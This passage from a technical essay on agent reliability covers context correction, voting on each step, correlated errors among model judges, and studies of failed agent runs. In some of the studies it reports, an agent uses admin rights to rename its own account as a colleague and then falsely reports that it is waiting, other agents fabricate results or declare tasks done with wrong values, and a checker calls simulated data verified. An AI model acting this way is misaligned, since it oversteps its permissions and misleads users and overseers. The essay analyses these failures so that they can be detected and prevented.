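| Wrong state carried forward | Later updates are right, but the result stays wrong | Correct the state |
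| Imitation of past errors | New errors become more frequent as the share of old ones in the history rises | Remove the errors from the context |
| Length alone | Accuracy falls even with a clean history | Start with a fresh context |

Correcting the state worked in Serval's ledger. When a reminder of the true count came before each new record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. But the reminder came from a program that had the true count. A harness can easily track the true value of a count or an account balance. It can't do this for a belief such as "this is the file that computes prices", which has to be checked with a test or a second look.

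Removing errors from the context is riskier than the running-sum test suggests. In that test, the total existed only in the conversation, so correcting the history also corrected the total. An agent's mistakes also remain in files and databases, and editing the history doesn't fix them there.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using a task in which an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right value for each slot. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history in different ways, left the wrong value in the plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there.

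| What the history contained | Next slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| The original record | 50% |
| The record and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The record and a note naming the error and the correct value | 66% |
| A false record in which the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The models did worse with the false record than with the original mistake, even though the record contained the right answer. They probably treated the slot as finished and didn't go back to it, but that can't fully explain the result, because they also did worse on other slots. Besides being true, the truthful note had the advantage of coming as a message from the user instead of appearing among the agent's own actions. Most of its benefit was limited to the slot it named.

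In a second experiment, on simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the state. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database and either kept or undid the change. The next model then saw a message saying that the change had succeeded or failed. When the change had been undone, a false success message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change had been kept, a false failure message lowered it from 49% to 38%. In tasks where the agent had added an entry to the database, a false failure message also led Claude Sonnet 5 to add it again about half the time, which with an email or a payment would mean sending it twice.

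Mismatches like these also arise when no experimenter introduces them. In the runs that supplied the frozen states, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's history listed as successfully entered. A harness that summarises such a history will carry the error into the summary.

Starting a fresh context avoids the problem of length, and usually stops the model from imitating its earlier errors too, because most of them are left out. Chen and colleagues point out that a long task doesn't need a long context, because the harness can summarise or discard material along the way. In the running-sum test, Gemma3 12B kept going for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and it did better the fewer it saw. This works for sums because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, which is true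 of few real tasks.

Most tasks therefore need a summary. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered questions over 100 turns. When they had the full conversation, their accuracy started at about 60% and was roughly 10% after turn 20. It stayed high when they had a verified summary of the current state instead. The summary corrects the state, removes old errors and shortens the input, so we can't tell from this result which of the three helped most. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) uses a model's behaviour with a short context as the example for its behaviour in a long task.

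Irrelevant text can cause errors that look like an effect of length. Serval's model never miscounted in 8,000 steps under normal conditions, but it miscounted in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. At step 100, the block made the input only about 14% longer. Without the block, the input grew past that size later in the run and the count stayed correct, so the number of words can't have caused the errors. A list of the codes already seen also disrupted the count, though it should have been useful. Developers should therefore test even helpful additions to the context before relying on them.

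In the invoice job, suppose the agent has edited the abandoned price file and built up a long history. A fresh agent that starts from the summary "discount calculation fixed" has a false record, as the models in the test did, and will probably look for the fault elsewhere. The developer should undo the edit, then start the new agent with a note that the calculation still needs fixing, and in which file.

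## A million-step puzzle solved without error: voting at every step

A fresh context is safest when a short summary holds everything the next step needs. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle meets this condition. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To choose the next move, the player needs to know only the current positions and the last move. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

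In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a language model solve the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. The harness sampled several answers for every move and chose one by vote. If the model had answered only once per move and got 99.9% of moves right, its chance of finishing would have been below one in 10⁴⁵⁰.

### One model call per move

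The leading models of 2025 couldn't write out long solutions in a single answer. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) recounts an Apple study in which the models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

The harness, called MAKER, makes new model calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the last move, the current positions and a strategy, so the model doesn't have to plan. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting positions, which go into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out older answers, so the model can't imitate mistakes in them as the models in the running-sum test did.

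To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random selection of moves. The rates stayed stable as they added disks. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token. Total cost depends on both, because a less accurate model needs more votes. The cheapest proprietary model overall was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. The open model GPT-OSS-20B would have cost even less, at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, but the service hosting it was less reliable.

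In the full run, GPT-4.1 mini got about one answer in a thousand wrong, not counting unusually long answers. The harness collected at least three answers for each move, or more than three million in total.

### Deriving the voting rule

The harness keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case for the vote.

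Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). That is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the probability of the original sequence, whatever j is. Every win for the right answer has such a mirror image, so a wrong result is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as a right one. The vote ends sooner or later, which gives

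P(step succeeds) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. With k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in 970,000 steps. A run of 1,048,575 steps then has 1.08 expected errors and succeeds with probability e^(−1.08), or 34%. With k = 4, the vote is wrong once in 96 million steps, and the run succeeds 99% of the time.

| Lead needed to win, k | Success of the whole run at a 0.1% error rate | At 1% | At 10% |
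|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

At a 1% error rate, raising k by one divides the number of expected errors by 99. A lead of five would therefore give the same 99% success on a run 99 times as long, with over 100 million steps. Since multiplying the length by a fixed factor adds a fixed number to k, the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For n steps and a small acceptable chance of failure δ, it is approximately

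k ≈ ln(n/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), so a lead of four at a 1% error rate takes 4.1 votes. By comparison, getting through a million steps at 99% success without voting would require an error rate of about one in a hundred million.

Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success and calculated that they needed k = 3. This value of k is the right choice for any error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36%.

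Voting works only because each call makes a single move. If a call made 1,000 moves at a 1% error rate per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the rest would still cost money to generate.

### Steps where most samples are wrong

The samples for one move are independent in the sense that each is generated without access to the others. But the formula also assumes that p is the same at every step, and more votes help only where p is above one half.

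Suppose that at one step in 10,000, 60% of samples give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins the vote 23% of the time with k = 3 and 2% of the time with k = 10, so more votes make the result worse. A run of this length would contain about 105 such steps. Even if the right answer had a 50% chance at each, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in 4 × 10³¹. Yet these steps would raise the average error rate by only 0.006 percentage points, so measuring the average would hardly detect them.

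Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer 10,000 random moves twice, and it never got the same move wrong both times. This is the expected result if errors are independent, but the test was too small to rule out the problem. If one step in 10,000 were as bad as the one in the example, the test would still have shown no double errors about 70% of the time. The full run is better evidence, because it covered every step of this puzzle and the right answer won each vote.

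The errors were also not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the harness accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

MAKER reduces such double errors by discarding suspect answers and sampling again, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. It rejects any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and it checks that the new positions contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, the model wrongly concluded that it could move disk 2 from underneath disk 1. This gave it three possible moves where there should have been only one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much,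 but they accounted for many of the double errors.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, more than any other. The two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it contain the same mistake. The model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, took disk 14, rather than disk 2, for the top disk, and put disk 13 on that peg. Disk 13 is at the start of the list in one answer and at the end in the other. The harness counts two answers as the same only if both the move and the positions match, so votes for this misreading went to two different candidates. The right answer won and kept extending its lead when the researchers drew more samples, but the split may have made the win easier.

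For harder cases, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples or mixing different models. Rewording should help when the prompt's particular wording causes the error, but it won't help much if the model can't do the step at all.

### A puzzle that defeats the vote

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of checkers must swap places along a row. The prompt again supplied the strategy, and OpenAI's o4-mini made one move per call.

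| Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting succeeded on a puzzle of more than a million moves but failed on one of fewer than 200, where the error rate was close to zero at most steps but above 50% at a few. At the hardest steps, o4-mini mostly lost count in a long row of identical checkers and left one out.

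The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's own method. It accepts a move immediately if all the first samples agree. Otherwise, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the harness takes a vote among the moves these sequences contain for the current step. A hard step can be easier when the model starts from an earlier position. At one step, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini, the method used about four to five times as many tokens as simple voting. The method also accepts a wrong move if all the first samples agree on it, so Pushkin and Abbé drew 70 first samples per step on the largest puzzles.

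A simpler check might have worked here. When o4-mini leaves out a checker, the row it returns is too short, and a few lines of code could reject it, just as MAKER rejects a position with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red flags can catch systematic errors in general, which is fair for errors that don't show in the answer. But when a developer knows a rule that every correct answer obeys, testing for it takes less compute and is more reliable than adding votes.

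Voting can also do harm when a model judges work instead of producing it. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models checked the steps of altered mathematical solutions, and majority voting reportedly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on one kind of question from 76% to 32%. That model would have been the cheapest choice for the Hanoi puzzle. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting hurt two small models on 57% and 66% of 198 difficult science questions.

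*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) nevertheless proposes step-by-step voting for business tasks. It assumes that errors are independent because each sample has its own random seed and temperature setting. But a new seed only gives a new draw from the model's possible answers. If 60% of those answers contain the same mistake, about 60% of the draws will too.

### One model as another's checker

If repeated samples from one model share its mistakes, adding a second model might help. Checkers Jumping offers some support for this, since the hard steps differed largely between models, but larger studies are less encouraging.

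Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions and looked at how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. (Some agreement would occur even without any link between the models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.)

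This affects any model that acts as a judge. If it compares other models' answers with its own, it passes a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. The underrating happens because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer to the question is wrong.

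Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the two error rates are equal, ρ is the degree of dependence from the reactor study.

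In a test of 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading the models' internal activity, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. The formula shows why the gain is so small. At such high error rates, a checker's accuracy matters more than its family. If each model accepts 25% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 13% to 11%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 7%.

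The balance is different when errors are rare, as they should be at most steps of an agent's run. Nearly all joint failures then come from dependence between errors, as in THERP's equations, so a lower correlation is worthwhile. But the models that Gorbett and colleagues tested made errors often, so their correlations may not hold at steps where errors are rare.

They also offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The developer gives the two models both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. These cases made up a large part of the shared errors, and nearly all of them in some comparisons.

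Adding more checkers brings rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For m judges with an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

m / (1 + (m − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the "errors" are on items where people also disagree. A panel checking facts or code might do better.

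Adding more agents to the vote doesn't remove the errors they share either. According to a formula in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a majority vote of infinitely many agents is still wrong 2% of the time if each agent is right 90% of the time and the correlation between the hidden tendencies behind their answers is 0.4.

The correlation between pairs can make a large group look safer than it is. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote or choice among these models' answers can solve such a problem. Seventeen is a small count, but Chen found a similar excess in programming. In a multiple-choice test of 79 science questions, each question was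 answered correctly by at least one model, but when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on 10. Part of the difference is luck, since at least one model in a large group will usually guess the right letter. An agent's work is more like writing an answer than choosing one, so multiple-choice tests probably make a panel of checkers look better than it would be in practice.

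A vote can also let weak models overrule a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a second model could correct a weaker one, but that combining the two had no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

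A developer who can run one good checker should therefore prefer it to a panel of mediocre ones, and choose it by how many of the agent's actual errors it catches. A model from another family is worth trying as a checker, but it may still fail on the same steps.

### Scoring a person and an AI together

A person might be a better partner for a model than another model would be, because people and models have different weaknesses. Radpour (2026) builds on this idea in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responding to a laboratory safety benchmark that had judged models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that the benchmark should score the person and the AI together. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, so together they catch 94%. If the researcher is tired and spots only half, the pair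 still catches 85%.

Like pⁿ, this calculation multiplies probabilities and so requires independence. Radpour says the gain depends on weakly correlated errors, but the calculation sets the correlation to zero. With Gorbett and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.3 raises the share of missed hazards from 6% to 11.5%. In the worst case, the AI misses everything the researcher misses, and the share stays at 20%.

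There are good reasons to expect a low correlation. A model doesn't get tired at night or stop noticing a hazard after walking past it for months. But the model and the researcher may both miss a hazard that the written description leaves out. The correlation can also rise once they work together, since a researcher who relies on the AI may stop looking. Radpour calls uncritical deference the most dangerous case.

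The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning. Radpour cites a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a large improvement, but 55% of the errors remained, while Radpour's examples assume that 30–40% would. The AI may have been less accurate than in those examples, its errors may have overlapped with the doctors', or the doctors may have ignored some of its advice.

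Scoring the person and the AI together is still the right approach if the AI's job is to assist the person. The benchmark would have to record which hazards each misses alone and which they miss when working together, because two separate accuracy scores can't show this.

### Tasks that suit step-by-step voting

Three properties of the Hanoi puzzle made the million-step run possible. Its steps are small enough for a cheap model to get each one right far more than half the time. The strategy for choosing each step is known in advance. And a program can compare two answers exactly. Voting also has no effects outside the computer, because the harness selects a move before anything depends on it.

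Some office work comes close to this. A company that has to copy the date, supplier and total from a million invoices into a database could have a model read each field several times and compare the results. Fixing the software that prints the invoices is different, because two correct edits may not share a line of code and the steps aren't known in advance.

Such tasks do contain smaller steps, though, and models may be able to find them, which is the best argument for extending the method. In a further experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply large numbers without a prescribed procedure. Some calls proposed ways to divide the problem, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above what a single call achieved.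 If this works for other tasks, reliability would depend less on a very capable model. Each call would also receive and affect only a small part of the task, making it easier to audit. Cognizant envisions such systems in hospitals, factories and government.

However, multiplication still has one right answer and well-known ways of dividing it up. In open-ended work, the serious errors often occur when the task is divided into steps. If a request is ambiguous, every sample may divide it according to the same misreading, and voting on the later steps will then make the system carry out the wrong plan very reliably. Calls that see only one step are also unlikely to notice the mistake, since they lack the context in which the plan looks wrong. Answers are also harder to compare. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing,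 but that adds another checker that can make errors.

Voting works best when every step is small, known and easy to compare, but a programmer can often write ordinary code to do such tasks without a language model. The Hanoi strategy, for example, takes only a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and reply that they chose the puzzle to test whether model calls can be chained reliably, and it is a good test of that. Voting is most promising for tasks such as reading a million untidy invoices, where no simple program can do the step but two answers are still easy to compare.

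For most agent tasks, that favours voting on particular decisions instead of on every step. When fixing the invoice software, before the agent edits anything, the harness could ask it ten times which file computes prices. File names are easy to compare, and if the answers differ, the agent can look more closely or ask the developer. If all ten answers are the abandoned file, more samples probably won't reveal the mistake. Changing a price in that file and printing an invoice would, because the total would stay the same.

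## Ninety-five failed runs: where errors entered and why recovery failed

Printing a test invoice helps only if the agent checks the total and revises its assumption about the file. In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues examined how often this kind of correction happens in failed runs. They traced each of 95 failed runs back to the error that caused the failure, then checked whether the run contained evidence against the error, whether anyone noticed that evidence, and what happened next.

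Their opening example is the agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. This run comes from another collection and isn't one of the 95. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with no code copied and the account still under its new name.

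Two of the agent's observations showed what had gone wrong, but the agent reacted to neither. Waiting is sensible after asking Alex a question, so a checker that evaluated each step separately would have passed nearly all of the 81 turns.

### Two collections and a model as annotator

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a collection of failed attempts at research questions. Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal agent, produced 29 of these. CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of experts for each question, produced the other 59. The last 7 runs come from MAD, a collection of logs from several multi-agent systems.

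Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run from start to finish and filled in 38 fields. It had to identify the earliest error that contributed to the final failure and cite a step or line for every event it recorded.

Wang and colleagues haven't yet compared these records with a human annotator's, but Who&When includes a human label for the step that decided each failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the human-labelled step acted on. The comparison is reasonable support for the timing of the errors, but weaker support for the evidence, which is easier to recognise for an annotator who knows that the run failed.

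### Early errors and late symptoms

The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. Many runs were short. In a typical nine-step CaptainAgent run, the 18% mark falls in the second step.

In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up. For example, some agents passed a placeholder to a tool instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation. Ten CaptainAgent teams never saw the real question because the manager had given them a garbled or different one.

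Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in a much larger study, *Failure as a Process*. They examined 1,794 runs by seven models in three harnesses on command-line tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Claude drafted the labels here too, but two people reviewed every failed run. Among the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

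In one of these runs, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output to mean the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

Agents often have very little time to correct a decisive error. The median gap between that error and the point of no return was one step, although in 239 runs it was more than ten. But Zhao and colleagues define the point of no return as the moment after which no successful recovery occurred, so a better agent might still have recovered.

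Early errors don't prove that agents perform worst at the start of a run. Each run can have only one first fatal error, so these errors would skew early even if every step carried the same risk. If 34% of runs avoided a fatal error, matching this study's success rate, equal risk at every step would put half of the first fatal errors in the first 37% of the run. The medians of 7 and 27 steps suggest the actual figure is about 26%. Some of the difference may arise because failed runs grow longer while the agent tries to repair the error.

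When errors enter also depends on the task. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of 1,000 runs. Errors often began with the initial reasoning on question-answering tasks, while agents on tasks with many tool calls tended to fail later, by breaking a rule.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on tasks they had lengthened by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. A language model classified the failures, and the researchers compared its labels with people's on 40 runs. An agent can make a planning error at the first step, but it can forget a constraint only later in a run. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure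 built up gradually.

### The recovery chain

An agent recovers from an error when evidence against the error appears, someone notices, and the response removes the cause. As with THERP's recovery factors, the probability of recovery is a product:

r = P(evidence appears) × P(someone notices it) × P(the response removes the cause)

Each probability assumes that the previous link held. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes a run in which all three links held. An agent had to set a spending limit in dollars equivalent to 20,000 yuan. It requested the conversion but set the limit to 20,000 in the same step, before seeing the result. When the conversion returned 2,857.14, the agent noticed that it had used the wrong currency and set the limit again.

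In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the chain broke at every link.

| What happened | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| A response followed, such as a retry or a new plan | 34 |
| The response removed part of the wrong state | 4 |
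| The response removed all of it | 0 |

Evidence of the error was usually available. In 32 of the 68 runs, it was already available when the agent made the error. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

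Recovery attempts outnumbered flagged errors, so some agents retried or replanned although no one had identified what was wrong. Even correct warnings rarely helped. Magentic-One's orchestrator tracks progress and often noticed that its team was repeating itself. It then ordered a new plan, but that plan relied on the same false assumption, and the team began repeating itself in a different way.

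A new plan fails again because the agent bases it on the same false belief. Suppose the agent fixing the invoice software believes that the abandoned file computes prices, and a test invoice still shows the old total. It may change the rounding, rewrite the function or restart the program. These would be sensible fixes if the file computed prices, but it doesn't, so none of them can work. It would be more useful to check whether the shop uses the file at all.

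In the runs that Zhao and colleagues labelled, 24% of failed agents mainly repaired the wrong problem after the point of no return. They typically continued for another 21 steps and accounted for 39% of all the steps that failed agents wasted. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. A harness could therefore prompt an agent to reconsider its diagnosis after, say, ten steps of repair, although some repairs take longer only because the problem is hard.

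Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested replanning directly. They had Qwen3-14B do household tasks in ALFWorld and gave it one observation that was two actions out of date. Four actions later, they split the run into copies that continued from the same state.

| What the harness did | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Asked the agent to replan | +1.5 |
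| Looked at the room again and showed the agent the result | +13.4 |
| Looked again but hid the result | +10.5 |

Replanning alone had no clear effect. Looking again helped, but most of the gain remained when the harness hid the corrected description from the agent, so reading it wasn't the main cause. Xiao and colleagues don't establish what the main cause was. Their experiment is good evidence against replanning as a remedy, but weaker evidence that agents need fresh information.

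### Why failed runs can't give a recovery rate

The zero in the last row of the recovery table is almost unavoidable because the collections contain only failed runs, and a run would probably have succeeded if a response had removed the whole cause. The annotation method also excludes repaired errors, because it records only errors whose consequences lasted to the end of the run. Agents did repair some errors. In most of the 11 cases where Claude chose a later step than the human label, the agents had corrected the labelled error and then failed because of another one.

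If two agents each make an error in 1,000 runs, and one recovers 900 times and the other 100 times, a collection of their failures would contain 100 runs by the first agent and 900 by the second. The collection alone couldn't show how often either agent recovers, because it would exclude every full recovery. It also couldn't show whether ignoring evidence leads to failure, since successful agents might ignore just as much.

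Some of the runs also ended before the agents could recover. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators attributed the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

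To estimate a recovery rate, researchers need every run that contains an error, including those that succeed. In such a sample, Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Zhao and colleagues report that 71% of their 610 successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Combining those recovered runs with the 1,184 failed runs, each of which had a decisive error, gives a recovery rate of about 27%. This is close to the 30.5% from Rahman and colleagues, but both studies drew many of their runs from the same public collection, so they don't confirm each other independently.

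Recovery differed greatly between tasks. In the sample from Rahman and colleagues, software agents solved the task after 72% of first mistakes, compared with 19% for agents working in a terminal. Failing tests showed the software agents their mistakes, and passing tests confirmed the repairs. The software agents weren't better at noticing errors themselves, and missed 76% of them in their own reasoning. Terminal agents more often knew that something was wrong but couldn't fix it. The overall recovery rate is low largely because the collection has three times as many terminal runs as software runs. Rahman and colleagues treat their recovery figures as an indication of direction because these samples are smaller than their others.

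Recovery rates also depend on how recovery is defined. Li and Cai had a language model look for errors in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, and counted a recovery only if the agent corrected all of them, which happened in 14.2% of the runs with errors. On one of their two benchmarks, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 96% of runs had an error, and the agent corrected everything in only 3.4% of those. Yet Qwen3-8B solved about a third of the tasks there, so roughly three in ten runs with an error must have succeeded. Either many of the errors were harmless or the model checking for errors flagged steps that weren't wrong.

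Researchers can also create the right sample by planting faults. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when no fault was planted. They completed 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do when a fault was planted. But an agent may find a planted fault easier to spot than an error in its own reasoning, because the fault comes from outside.

Including successful runs lets us test whether using evidence matters. In Zhao and colleagues' data, visible signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with visible signs, agents acted on at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Runs with a visible sign therefore succeeded 57% of the time when the agent acted on one and 6% of the time when it didn't.

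This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of reacting. In failed runs, a reaction counted only if it came before the point of no return, and the first sign often came after that point. Errors that produce clear signs early may also be easier to fix. Still, successful and failed runs differed far more in whether the agent used the evidence than in whether there was any.

### Finding the step to return to

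To undo an error, a harness has to identify where the error began. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The table shows the best result for each kind of run.

| Kind of run | Average steps | Exact step found | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 28 | 27% | 49% |
| Terminal work | 33 | 32% | 54% |
| Scientific data analysis | 10 | 63% | 84% |

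The models also did worst on the longest runs within each kind of task, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

The judge models were better at detecting that a run contained a mistake than at locating it, but GPT-5.5 flagged too many runs and Claude Opus 4.6 too few. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the faulty runs.

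Judging a run while it is still going is harder still. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether it had already passed the point of no return. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18% of the runs that had passed that point when it knew just the name of the task. Detection rose to 29% when it also saw the requirements, and from 3% to 22% for errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement. A checker needs to know what the user asked for, since a run that solves the wrong problem can look normal. Even with the requirements, the model raised the alarm before the point of no return in fewer than one run in ten.

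When it is unclear where the error began, it makes sense for the harness to roll back further than the judge's estimate. The agent may have to repeat some work, but a shorter rollback could leave the error in place.

### Controls that could have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which controls could have detected the error and acted on the affected part of the system. Claude could name several controls per run and picked one as the most direct.

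| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Written task contract, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
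| Checkpoints | 1 | 0 |

A task contract, which states what counts as finished and what the agent may do, would have forbidden renaming an account to ask a question. A rule that agents may store only facts with a source would have stopped most of the fabrications, so it is often the most direct control.

Nobody tried any of these controls on the runs, so the figures are better read as upper limits. A judge could have seen the error in 74% of the runs but might not have recognised it, as the results on finding first mistakes and on live monitoring show. The low figure for tests also reflects the sample, because most of the tasks were research questions, which often involve no code to test.

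Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, and a restored agent would have followed it again. In the remaining 4, wrong information had spread to the agents' shared state, which restoring one agent doesn't correct. Checkpoints cover only one run in the table, presumably because a checkpoint doesn't detect errors. The count of 35 therefore holds only if something else has detected the error and found the right step.

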